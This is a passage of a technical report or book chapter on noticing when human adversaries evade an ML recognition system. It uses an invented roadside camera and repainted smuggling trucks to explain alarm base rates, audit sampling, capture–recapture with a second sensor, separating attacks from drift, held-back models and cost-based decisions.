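Suppose the roadside operator has a detector that catches 95% of the 80 repainted vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,920. It raises 76 true alarms and 99 false ones a day, so only 43% of its alarms are true. In general:

share of true alarms = d × n / (d × n + f × (N − n))

Here d is the share of tampered vehicles that the detector catches, f is its false alarm rate, n is the number of tampered vehicles and N is the total number of vehicles. When n is small, most alarms are false, even with a good detector. If the adversary has repainted only eight trucks, 7% of the alarms are true.

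The published rates are worse than these invented ones. Xu and colleagues also measured their detector on CIFAR-10 with a higher threshold. The table applies both results to the roadside traffic, assuming generously that they would hold for paint:

| Detector | Catches | Wrongly flags | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 76 | 99 | 43% |
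| Feature squeezing, usual threshold | 84.5% | 4.9% | 68 | 489 | 12% |
| Feature squeezing, higher threshold | 61.9% | 1.3% | 50 | 127 | 28% |

None of these settings stays within the operator's limit of about one false alarm per 10,000 vehicles, which is a hundredth of the rate Carlini and Wagner recommend for comparing detectors.

### When screening helps

The alarms are more useful if reviewers only glance at each photograph instead of fully investigating it. Of the 80 repainted trucks, the recognition model misses 56, and the detector would catch about 53 of those if it works equally well on trucks the model misses. It would also raise about 97 false alarms among the other unflagged vehicles. Reviewers would look at 150 extra photographs a day and find about 53 missed targets, whereas 150 unflagged photographs chosen at random would contain about one. This works only if reviewers can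 spot the tampering, as they could with zebra stripes or a strange sticker.

The daily number of alarms can also reveal a change, even if most of the alarms are false. It would be about 100 on an ordinary day and 175 after the repainting. Chance alone gives the daily total a standard deviation of about 10, and even if weather raised that to 25, the increase would be three standard deviations. A detector that caught only 30% of the repainted trucks would add about 23 alarms a day, which a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a limit of 5 standard deviations would pick up in about 12 days. Snow or a popular new lorry can also raise the count, so the operator still has to look at the photographs to find out what the extra vehicles have in common.

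Both uses depend on the disguise looking unfamiliar. If the 80 trucks carry a convincing supermarket livery, their features may resemble those of real supermarket trucks, and the recognition system may give the simplified and rebuilt pictures the same wrong label as the originals. The detector would then raise its usual 100 or so alarms a day, nearly all of them false, while 48 extra targets drove past undetected.

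## Estimating what the system misses

A truck disguised with convincing supermarket livery is one of the 9,770 vehicles that the camera lets pass, and the operator's records contain no sign of the mistake. To count it as a miss, the operator needs ground truth from outside the recognition model.

Operators cannot estimate how many targets the system misses by reviewing its flags. Reviewers would see the share of correct flags fall from 65% to 57% after the repainting, but that share would have fallen just as far if 53 targets had stayed off the road.

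Facebook's figures on hate speech have a similar problem. When the company began publishing them, its software had found 23.6% of the removed posts before any user reported them. By 2021 the figure was over 97%, but the company acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" (Facebook, 2021). The rate covers only removed posts, so it leaves out those that neither the software nor users noticed.

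### Auditing the unflagged vehicles

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the vehicles the camera did not flag. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,500 of these photographs every day. On an ordinary day, 20 of the 9,722 unflagged vehicles are targets, so the reviewer should find about 3. After the repainting, 68 of 9,770 are targets, so the reviewer should find about 10.

Chance moves these counts up and down. If misses occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly k of them when the average is λ:

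P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Adding up the probabilities for 8 or more gives 1.4% when the average is 3.1 and 82% when it is 10.4. An operator who raises an alarm at 8 finds will therefore have about five false alarms a year and will catch the repainting on its first day four times out of five. The next table compares this with a smaller and a larger audit, allowing ten seconds per photograph:

| Photographs a day | Reviewer's time | Average finds, before and after | Alarm at | False alarms per day | Chance of catching the change each day |
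|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 hours | 1.0 and 3.5 | 4 | 2.1% | 46% |
| 1,500 | 4.2 hours | 3.1 and 10.4 | 8 | 1.4% | 82% |
| 3,000 | 8.3 hours | 6.2 and 20.9 | 13 | 1.1% | 97% |

Even the smallest audit would catch this attack in just over two days on average. Larger audits are worth the money mainly against smaller attacks. With 30 repainted trucks instead of 80, the audit of 1,500 finds about 6 misses a day and raises an alarm on roughly one day in four.

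The audit also distinguishes between the two explanations for a fall to 230 flags. If only 147 targets used the road, the camera missed about 15 of them and the reviewer will find about 2 of those. If the camera missed 68, the reviewer will find about 10. An operator whose reviewer finds 10 knows that the model is missing more targets, though the cause could be fog rather than paint.

The finds also give an estimate of the detection rate. Ten misses in 1,500 photographs suggest about 65 among all 9,770 unflagged vehicles, which gives a detection rate of 132/(132 + 65), or 67%. But ten is a small count, consistent with anything from 31 to 120 misses, so the detection rate could be between 52% and 81%. A week of audits narrows the range to between 61% and 72%. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) corrects official counts of rooftop solar panels in a similar way. It treats a roof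 where its survey detected no panel as a possible miss instead of as proof that the roof is bare, and adjusts the total with error rates from a checked sample.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when misses are rare even a few mistakes matter a great deal. Suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of the missed targets and wrongly calls 0.2% of harmless vehicles targets. On an ordinary day the audit will then report about six finds, three of them wrong, and the alarm at 8 will go off more than one day in five. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a description of the daily audit at the image-sharing company Pinterest, give a standard correction:

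true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

r is the share of real violations that the labeller recognises, and f is the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly marks as violations. After the repainting, the reviewer would report about 12 finds, or 0.83%. The correction lowers that to 0.70%, or 68 vehicles in 9,770. The correction works only if the operator has measured r and f recently. The roadside operator could more simply have a second person check every find, since there are so few. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sometimes has two people label each sampled item and a third settle any disagreement.

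A second reviewer doesn't help with the supermarket truck. The audit will count it only if somebody also looks up the plate or police stop the truck in a random check. The operator must also still have the picture. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in IEEE Spectrum that systems that run AI on the sensor itself may not keep the original images people would need to recognise an attack.

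### Checking the likelier cases more often

Most of the 1,500 photographs show cars, but the targets are trucks. About 800 of the day's 1,000 trucks pass unflagged, and they include every missed target if the registration records are right. The operator could check 250 of those trucks and 250 of the other 8,970 unflagged vehicles. The truck sample alone would reveal about 6 missed targets on an ordinary day and 21 after the repainting, so checking these 500 photographs would find about as many as checking 3,000 random ones.

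Sampling unevenly distorts the total unless the operator corrects for it, by counting each find in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ 1/π_i, summed over the misses found

Here π_i is the chance that vehicle i was in the audit. A missed truck had a chance of 250/800, so it counts as 3.2 misses. A miss found among the other vehicles, such as a truck with a number plate copied from a car, counts as 36. The operator has to keep that second group in the audit, or the estimate would leave out adversaries with copied plates.

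Pinterest's audit works on this principle. Every day the company draws a random sample of the images and videos that people viewed, favoring items with many views or high risk scores from its safety models. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring item some chance of selection. Over a year of daily runs, this raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, compared with choosing by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the type of violation, the company can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. The roadside operator needs so few labels because the repainting more than triples the number of misses.

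A multimodal language model does most of Pinterest's labelling, at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. On a test set labelled by experts, its accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy, and people re-check a random part of each day's sample. An operator who faces camouflage has reason to be more careful with such labels, because the repainted cars that Fang and colleagues generated also fooled language models of this kind. Even at Pinterest, unclear cases and changes in what people post move the daily figure for many types of violation more than sampling does, and a larger sample would not remove either source of variation.

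Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested how much such methods reduce the number of labels needed. Their method divides the cases into groups, gives each group its share of the labels, and within each group favours cases where the model's score suggests an error. On a proprietary set of 342,035 cases, of which the model got 0.44% wrong, 500 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as accurate as about 3,200 random ones would. With 2,500 labels, the reduction fell to a factor of 4.5. On a small breast cancer dataset, choosing by score without grouping gave a slightly worse estimate than choosing at random.

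None of those datasets included an adversary, and using the model's own score to choose what to check is riskier when there is one. Suppose the roadside operator uses 400 of 500 checks on the 500 vehicles that scored just below the threshold and 100 on everything else. On an ordinary day, if 15 of the 20 misses score just below the threshold, the reviewer finds about 12. The repainted trucks score far lower, among thousands of cars, so after the repainting the reviewer finds only about 8, even though the misses have risen from 20 to 68.

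The inverse weighting is still right on average, but one day's estimate is nearly useless. On about half of all days, the reviewer finds no low-scoring trucks and estimates 9 misses. On the other days, each low-scoring truck found adds 93 to the estimate. It is better to choose what to review by something that is hard for the adversary to change, such as the wheelbase or the vehicle type on the registration record.

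An operator can also vary the size of the audit over time. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) tests how many fresh labels classifiers need to keep identifying the devices on a network accurately from their traffic. Labelling 0.1% of the traffic in each period kept the average F1 score at about 0.90. Labelling less in every period noticeably hurt performance, but labelling more when the devices' behaviour had changed and less when it had not did about as well as the constant 0.1%, with fewer labels. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), which studies how fast a monitor can raise an alarm with a limited number of labels, cites earlier systems built on the same idea, including Drift2Act, which uses evidence of drift to set the size of the audit.

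This saves labour when drift is ordinary, but an adversary who gets past the drift monitors would also keep the audit small. The operator should therefore set a minimum audit size, perhaps 500 photographs a day.

### A second sensor

Suppose the operator installs a radar next to the camera. The radar recognises targets by their size and shape, so paint doesn't affect it. After the repainting, the camera finds 132 targets and the radar finds 100, including 66 that the camera also found.

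The camera found 66 of the radar's 100 targets. If the radar's targets are typical of all targets, the camera finds about 66% of them, and its 132 must be 66% of the total. That makes 200. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In general:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of targets on both. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version that is more accurate for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which also gives about 200. Chance alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 180 to 220. The two sensors together found 166 different targets, so about 34 got past both.

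The estimate is sensitive to clerical errors. If the clocks disagree and the operator fails to match 6 of the 66 shared targets, the estimated total rises to 220. Ten harmless trucks on the radar's list would also raise it to 220, so someone has to confirm the radar's detections.

The operator can notice the change before the estimate is ready. On an ordinary day the radar finds about 10 targets that the camera did not flag, and that count usually varies by about three by chance. After the repainting it finds 34, so the change would be obvious on the first day. Reviewers would also have 34 missed trucks to look at without searching 1,500 photographs.

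### When both sensors miss the same trucks

Now suppose the operator buys a second camera instead, with the same weakness to paint. Each camera finds 108 of the 120 trucks in their old colours and 24 of the 80 repainted ones, or 132 in all. Even if the two cameras' errors are independent within each group, the trucks found by both will include about 97 in their old colours and 7 repainted ones, a total of 104. The formula then gives 132 × 132/104, or about 167 trucks.

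The true number is still 200. The operator would put the first camera's detection rate at 79% instead of 66% and would count about 35 misses instead of 68. It gets worse, because before the repainting the same two cameras would have given the correct total of 200. The operator would see the estimated number of targets fall from 200 to 167 and could reasonably conclude that fewer of them were using the road. Two cameras running an identical model on nearly identical pictures could be worse still. If they made exactly the same mistakes, the estimate would be 132 targets and no misses. (For the same reason, a held-back model that works from the deployed camera's pictures is a weaker check than a different kind of sensor.)

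Epidemiologists know this problem from using capture–recapture to estimate unreported cases of disease. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of 2012 cases in Wallonia, Belgium, compared official notifications with a list from microbiologists who were also obliged to notify cases. Patients on one list were therefore more likely to be on the other, and the study warns that this makes the estimated total too low and reporting look more complete than it is. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, on deaths at work in Norway, notes that nobody can directly test whether two sources are independent or whether every case is equally likely to appear in them. A third source allows at least a check, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends three or more, but found only one study that had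 used three.

Once somebody has noticed the paint, the operator can partly correct the estimate by applying the formula to each group separately. The old trucks give 108 × 108/97, or about 120, and the repainted ones give 24 × 24/7, or about 80. The total is again about 200, although the estimate for the repainted trucks is very rough because it rests on only 7 shared trucks.

Ships provide a real example of the same correction. Many vessels broadcast their position by radio through a system called AIS, but others do not. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the broadcasts with 24 radar images of fishing grounds in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Of the 493 radar detections, 391 matched a broadcasting vessel, and the other 102 were vessels that did not broadcast.

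The radar had also missed about a quarter of the broadcasting vessels, nearly all of them small. It detected more than 90% of ships 60 metres long but only about 20% of those 20 metres long. The silent vessels were mostly small too, so Kroodsma and colleagues corrected for length. They estimated 172 silent vessels in the Indian Ocean area, give or take 30, and 19 in the Pacific. The radar had detected 102 of these, so about 89 were detected by neither source. If they had assumed the radar detected silent vessels as often as broadcasting ones, they would have estimated only about 138, with 36 undetected. The correction was possible because the broadcasts gave the true length of hundreds of ships. A roadside operator could get equivalent data by driving trucks of known sizes past the radar.

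Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, matched satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions and found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. The AIS broadcasts alone suggested that Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing, but the satellite images placed 70% of the fishing vessels in Asia. The images also showed that the densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019 was west of the Korean Peninsula, in an area that earlier maps had missed. Some of these vessels were not hiding, since many have no duty to broadcast and satellites receive AIS signals poorly in some waters.

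Capture–recapture also works with two lists of reports. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two major reports of phishing sites over 80 days and estimated that they covered about 40% of the scams but 80% of the internet address blocks involved. Coverage can vary this much with what is counted, so an operator should decide what to count before trusting a coverage figure.

### Evidence from outcomes

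Some misses are discovered only through their consequences. In October 2022 a student was stabbed at an American school with a seven-inch knife that an Evolv Technologies AI weapons scanner had reportedly missed. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, school officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

Outcomes can also reveal gaps that no audit of photographs would find. In January 2025 a student shot and killed another student and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school's gun detection software was running but raised no alarm because the shooter did not brandish the gun in view of the cameras that used it, the software's maker confirmed to Undark (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). Reviewers could have checked every picture from those cameras and found no error. An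 audit of the roadside operator's photographs would likewise miss targets that take a side road around the camera.

The absence of bad outcomes is much weaker evidence. Baltimore has Evolv scanners in 27 high schools, which process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert on about 30% of them. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners found no weapons in the entire previous school year, and that a school official thought they seemed to be a deterrent. They may be, but the scanners would also have found no weapons if they had missed every one.

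It would be hard to settle this with random searches. If staff searched 300 of the students who set off no alert and found nothing, they could rule out only a miss rate above 1% of those students, so the scanners could still be missing up to 98 students a day. Lowering that limit to one student a day would take about 29,000 searches. When targets are this rare, having staff carry test weapons through the scanners is more practical. Meta has the same difficulty with the rarest violations of its rules and publishes only an upper limit for them.

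Evidence from outcomes usually arrives late. These delays for the roadside camera are invented, and the last column assumes 48 extra missed targets a day:

| Evidence | What the operator learns | Delay | Extra targets missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field report: police on another road stop a target that the camera let pass | One certain miss, with the truck available to inspect | 2 days | About 100 |
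| Complaint: a resident reports trucks using a yard at night | That something is getting through, but rarely which trucks | 3 weeks | About 1,000 |
| Captured material: police raid the paint workshop | The method, and perhaps a list of trucks | 2 months | About 2,900 |
| Later losses: an annual count of smuggled goods, or disputed payments at a bank | The size of the harm, long after the method may have changed | 4 months or more | 5,800 or more |

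Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) measures how long network intrusions go undetected, based on the security company's investigations during 2025. It found that 52% of victims discovered the intrusion themselves. Outsiders told 34%, and the attackers told the remaining 14%, usually to demand a ransom. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. The true medians are probably longer, because the data exclude intrusions that nobody has found. Smugglers who repaint trucks to avoid recognition have as little reason as spies to reveal what they did.

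Reports are also not proportional to the harm. At Pinterest, the violation rate measured in the audit correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues point out that some people don't report prohibited material because they were looking for it. Customers who buy smuggled goods won't report the trucks that carry them either. A rise in complaints is a good reason to investigate, but a steady number is poor evidence that the system still works.

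Late evidence also limits how far back the operator can search the archive for other trucks with the same paint. One backdoor that Mandiant tracked stayed in victims' networks for 393 days on average, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so many could no longer tell how the intruder had got in. If the roadside operator deletes most photographs after 90 days and finds the first repainted truck 122 days after the repainting began, only the random 1% remains from the first 32 days. That sample would contain about 15 of the some 1,500 extra misses from those days, or one every two days. This is still enough to date the start of the repainting to within a few days.

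## Telling an attack from other causes of change

When an audit or a second sensor shows that the system is missing more targets, the operator has to find out why before choosing a response. Retraining the model on repainted trucks won't help if wind has knocked the camera out of alignment.

### Five questions after an alarm

It makes sense to start with causes that are common and easy to check:

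1. Is a sensor or a piece of software at fault?
2. Has the season, the weather or the place changed?
3. Are fewer targets using the road?
4. Has a new kind of target appeared?
5. Is someone adapting to the system?

Software is the first cause to check because it fails often. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined outages of one of Google's oldest and largest machine learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share inherent to distributed systems (many computers working together) at 40%. These shares may not hold for a fall in flags, which is harder to notice than an outage, but checking the update log takes only minutes.

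The operator should also check whether the measurement method has changed. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* that malware detectors performed very differently on two Android datasets, although both came from the same period. Similarly, the roadside audit might find more misses because a more careful reviewer has started work.

The next table assumes that each cause has cut the daily flags from 278 to about 230. On an ordinary day the radar finds about 100 targets, and the audit of 1,500 unflagged photographs finds about 3 misses.

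| Cause | Radar finds | Audit finds | Model's result on the fixed test set | Harmless vehicles | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 100 | 10 | Worse | Scores may shift | With the update |
| Dirty or crooked lens | 100 | 10 | Same | Scores shift at one camera | Any time |
| Fog or winter light | 100 | 10 | Same | Scores shift at all nearby cameras | With the weather |
| Fewer targets | 74 | 2 | Same | Same | Often with a holiday or road closure |
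| New model of truck, similar in size | 100 | 10 | Same | Same | When the truck goes on sale, or later |
| Repainted trucks | 100 | 10 | Same | Same | Any time |

The radar and the audit separate a fall in targets from everything else, and harmless vehicles give away the fog, which affects everyone on the road. But a new model of truck and a coat of paint produce the same counts, so somebody has to look at the trucks that got through. (An adversary can also cause a sensor fault, for example by spraying the lens, so a dirty lens doesn't quite settle the matter.)

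The speed of a change does not reliably show whether an attack caused it. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, official guidance distinguishes drift from poisoning by the gradual nature of drift. An operator who applied that rule to evasion would mistake overnight snow for an attack, and would mistake an adversary's repainting of 80 trucks, one a day, for drift.

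### What the missed cases have in common

Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, investigated why a classifier trained on six months of Android apps from 2014 did badly on apps from later years. For each later month, they trained two more classifiers, adding data from half of that month's apps. One got both the malware and the harmless apps from that half, and the other got only the malware. The two performed about equally well, which suggests that the harmless apps had not changed much, since otherwise the classifier trained on them should have done better.

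Most of the malware that the original classifier missed and the comparison classifier caught came from two families, Dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua did not exist in the first six months, and a classifier trained on its early samples recognised 98.7% of the later ones, so it was a new family that changed little after it appeared. Airpush had been present from the start, but a classifier trained on its early samples recognised only 51.4% of the later ones, so the family had changed.

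An operator could run the same test on trucks by training a model on early photographs of one group and checking whether it recognises later photographs of that group. The test requires the true label for every case. Chow and colleagues had these labels because they worked years after the event, and they examined only the five largest families closely.

Knowing that a malware family has changed does not reveal why. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that malware authors also fix bugs and add features, and that their programming tools change. Only changes meant to avoid detection are adaptation. Changed families are also easy to overlook. *FARM* (2026) describes a malware classifier that marks samples unlike its training data. It marked only about a third of the samples from known families that had evolved, though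 it still classified 81% correctly.

Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin, in *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines*, narrow down the cause with three kinds of alarm. One watches the overall error rate, another watches the error rate within each class, and the last uses extra models that learn what each class has looked like so far. The combination of alarms points to a cause:

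| Alarms that go off | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Overall error rate only | A chance run of mistakes |
| Overall error rate and one class's error rate | The decision boundary was badly placed from the start |
| Appearance of a class only | The class is changing, but the model still copes |
| All three | The class has changed, and the model is failing |

No combination that the scheme rules out appeared in more than 5,000 runs on Android malware. The alarms depend on ground truth, and they do not distinguish a class that changed to evade the model from one that changed for other reasons.

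### Three marks of adversarial drift

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three characteristics that set adversarial drift apart from other drift:

- Only the malicious class changes.
- The change depends on the deployed model, because the adversary learns about the model before trying to evade it.
- The change makes the deployed model perform worse.

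Fog fails the first test because it changes the pictures of every vehicle. Replacing a worn-out truck fails the second, even if a smuggler does it, and adding a new tarpaulin fails the third if the camera can see through it.

The operator can check the first mark by comparing harmless vehicles with the reference period, and the third with an audit. The second is much harder to check, because it concerns what the adversary would have done if the model had been different. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental test. The method ignores the model for a while and assigns classes in a fixed pattern, then swaps the classes and repeats. If one kind of input becomes rarer whenever the system gives it a certain label, and becomes more common again when it doesn't, the people who produce those inputs are reacting to the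 labels.

In simulations where people abandoned whatever the system labelled in a certain way, the method detected a strong reaction in 94–100% of runs and a weaker one in half. It also reported a reaction in 10% of runs without one, and in up to 20% in other experiments. It failed completely on a set of credit card payments of which only 0.172% were fraudulent, which is discouraging for anyone looking for rare targets. Gower-Winter and colleagues simulated all the reactions because no real data with known reactions existed.

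The method also requires deliberate mistakes. A roadside operator would have to let known targets pass and send police after harmless drivers. Comparing dates and places would be easier. If a new paint scheme appears a week after the fines begin, and only on roads with cameras, the adversary is probably reacting to the cameras.

### The held-back model

Sethi and Kantardzic use the second mark to build a detector. If the adversary adapts to the deployed model, the change should fool that model more than it fools a model the adversary has never encountered. In their example, two features are each 1 for harmless inputs and 0 for malicious ones. If the deployed model uses both features, an adversary who probes it learns to set both to 1, and its inputs then look exactly like harmless ones. If the deployed model uses only the first feature, the adversary learns to change that one and cannot find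 out that the other matters.

Their method works as follows:

1. Rank the features by how well they separate the classes, and deal them alternately into two sets.
2. Train one model on each set. Deploy the first model and keep the second one's answers secret.
3. Use the training data to measure how often the two models normally disagree and how much that varies.
4. Keep a running average of the disagreement on new inputs, and raise an alarm if it moves more than three standard deviations from normal.
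5. Label a batch of new inputs. If the deployed model's accuracy has fallen by a similar margin, treat the drift as real and retrain both models.

The running average in step 4 is:

PD_t = λ × PD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) × Dis_t, with λ = (N − 1)/N

Dis_t is 1 if the models disagree on input t and 0 if they agree. When N is 500, each input has a weight of 0.2% in the average, so a single unusual input barely changes it.

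Suppose the roadside operator's held-back model uses only a truck's outline and wheel positions. It flags 85% of targets and 2% of the 800 harmless trucks, and its errors are independent of the deployed model's. The useful quantity is the number of trucks that the held-back model flags and the deployed one lets pass:

| Situation | Trucks flagged only by the held-back model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 33 |
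| 80 trucks repainted | 74 |
| Only 147 targets on the road | 28 |

The ordinary count varies by about 6 by chance, so the repainting would stand out on the first day. A quiet day for smugglers would reduce the flags by the same amount but would not trigger the alarm.

To get this warning, the operator must deploy a weaker model that uses only half the features. On a dataset of phishing pages, Sethi and Kantardzic found that accuracy fell from 96.3% with all features to 92.1% for the weaker of the two halves. On spam it fell only from 96.2% to 95.9%. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that this loss is worth accepting. A model that uses every feature is harder to evade at first, but an adversary who eventually succeeds will have learned to look just like harmless traffic, so nobody will be able to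 detect the attack or retrain against it.

### What the tests measured

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the method on streams of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. A simulated adversary probed the deployed model, discarded the attempts it was unsure of, and attacked halfway through the stream. After an attack, one version of the method kept the same two sets of features, and the other divided the features between the sets again. The table shows accuracy over the whole stream.

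| Data | Model never updated | Held-back model, same sets | Held-back model, new sets | Every input labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Both versions detected every attack and needed labels for only 2.5–5% of the inputs. An earlier detector, which flags a growing number of inputs near the decision boundary, missed all four attacks because the adversary had avoided that region. Reassigning the features usually improved accuracy, but it puts previously secret features into the deployed model, where a patient adversary can learn about them.

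Disagreement between models is also a good guide to which inputs people should check. In one test, 5% of the inputs were malicious, and the operator could label only 25 of the 500 that followed an alarm. When the operator took up to half of the 25 from inputs on which the models disagreed, 48% of the labelled inputs were malicious and the F1 score for the stream was 0.84. With random choice, the figures were 4% and 0.66.

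But Sethi and Kantardzic drew the harmless inputs in these streams from the same pool throughout, so an attack was the only kind of drift that could occur. The results are good evidence that a held-back model can detect an adversary who has studied the deployed one, but no evidence that it can distinguish such an adversary from fog. Suppose fog cuts the deployed model's detection rate to 60% and the held-back model's to 70%. The held-back model would then flag about 72 trucks that the deployed model missed, almost the same number as after the repainting.

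### Cases that break the marks

A crude disguise may fool both models. If a tarpaulin hides a truck's outline as well as its colour, each model might flag only 30% of the 80 disguised trucks. The number flagged only by the held-back model would then be about 43 if the models' errors were independent and 26 if they missed exactly the same trucks, compared with the usual 33. The operator might see no change, or even a fall that looks reassuring. The second mark fails too, since an adversary who throws a sheet over a truck hasn't learned anything about the model. Most known attacks on working systems are this simple, which limits how much a held-back model can help unless it uses a different sensor.

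Conversely, a change can have the first and third marks without any adaptation. Smugglers may buy a new model of lorry because it is cheap. Only the targets change, and the camera gets worse at finding them. Chow and colleagues found a real example in the decline they traced to the malware families Dnotua and Airpush. They trained their classifier years after the malware appeared and never deployed it, so the malware writers cannot have been reacting to it, though they may well have been reacting to other detectors. The camera's operator can check whether the new lorry is also selling well among honest hauliers, and whether smugglers use it on roads without cameras.

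An adversary can also hide behind a natural change. Suppose a supermarket introduces a new livery in March and the adversary paints its trucks to match in the same week. Because harmless trucks have changed too, the operator can't recognize the attack by a change limited to the adversary's trucks, and the supermarket's press release appears to explain the new appearance. The operator would have to count the trucks in the new livery and compare the total with the size of the supermarket's fleet, or look up the trucks' registered owners.

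The third mark excludes failed attempts. If the stripes on Russian trucks don't make recognition worse, they are not adversarial drift by this definition, though an operator would still want to know about the attempt. The marks are better treated as evidence than as a pass-or-fail test.

### Turning signs into a probability

Suppose that 5% of the operator's alarms have turned out to be attacks. After a new alarm, staff find two signs. Several trucks have gained the same new look, which is 10 times likelier under attack than otherwise. The scores of trucks that the camera has seen before have also dropped sharply, which is 6 times likelier under attack. Bayes' rule combines these figures most simply as odds:

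odds of attack = (0.05 / 0.95) × 10 × 6 ≈ 3.16

probability = 3.16 / (1 + 3.16) ≈ 76%

Counts make the same calculation easier to follow. Out of 1,000 alarms, about two years' worth at ten a week, 50 are attacks and 950 are not. Suppose the new look appears in 80% of attacks and 8% of other alarms, and the drop in scores appears in 60% of attacks and 10% of other alarms. If the signs are independent, both appear in 24 of the attacks (50 × 0.8 × 0.6) and 7.6 of the other alarms (950 × 0.08 × 0.1). Attacks therefore again make up 76% of the alarms with both signs (24 of 31.6).

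These two signs are probably not independent. When a haulage company repaints its fleet, the new paint changes how its trucks look and also lowers their scores. Suppose 30% of harmless alarms with a new look also show a drop in scores, rather than 10%. Then 22.8 harmless alarms show both signs, and the probability of an attack is 24/46.8, or 51%. If the drop in scores adds no information once staff have seen the new look, the probability is 34%.

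| How the signs are related | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| Independent | 76% |
| Drop in scores only twice as likely under attack, once the new look is known | 51% |
| Drop in scores adds nothing | 34% |

It helps to look for several signs of an attack that have different innocent explanations. For example, repainting a fleet would not increase the number of trucks that radar detects but the camera misses, unless the repainted trucks were targets. It also would not make new appearances spread just after police had let the first few trucks through.

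The share of alarms that are attacks matters as much as the signs. With two independent signs of the same strength, the probability of an attack is 38% if that share is 1% and 94% if it is 20%. The operator can estimate the share from the log of past alarms, but the estimate will be too low if staff wrongly closed some attacks as harmless. Trial attacks show how often each sign appears under attack, and the reference period shows how often it appears otherwise. Both rates come from small samples, so a range is safer than a single figure.

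### How sure the operator needs to be

The operator can make two errors. Responding to a harmless change wastes the cost of the response, and waiting during an attack lets targets through. A response is worth its cost when:

probability of attack > cost of the response / loss it would prevent

Suppose that waiting a week for better evidence lets 336 extra targets past (48 a day), and that each one costs society $500. The loss is then $168,000. If the response would prevent all of it, the thresholds for some invented costs are:

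| Response for one week | Cost | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|
| Extra police checks | $20,000 | 12% |
| Emergency retraining | $100,000 | 60% |
| Closing the road to trucks | $250,000 | Never |

At estimates of 34% and 51%, the operator should order the extra police checks but not the retraining. At 76% both are worthwhile, so a wrong assumption about independence would change the decision on retraining. If the checks would catch only half of the extra targets, the threshold for ordering them doubles to 24%, which is still below all three estimates.

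A week's delay matters less for a camera that looks for drivers holding phones than for one that guards a military base, so the same evidence can justify different responses. In any system, requiring the same level of proof for every response would be a mistake. If the operator waited until it was 60% confident of an attack before doing anything, it would delay the easy police checks, which are also the quickest way to find out whether the trucks belong to smugglers or to a haulage company that has repainted them.

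## Responding to an attack without helping the adversary

Extra police checks are quick to order, but whenever police stop a repainted truck, the adversary learns that the paint may no longer work. The operator has to weigh both the cost of each response and what it reveals to the adversary, while targets keep getting through.

### How long the system stays weak

In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues divide a defender's reaction into stages. The time to notice an attack varies enormously and depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, or statistical alerts. Developing a patch or other countermeasure takes days to weeks. Installing a software update then takes hours, but training staff takes weeks. The study draws on the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, when it mattered how fast each side recognised that the enemy had defeated one of its devices, withdrew it and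 issued a new one.

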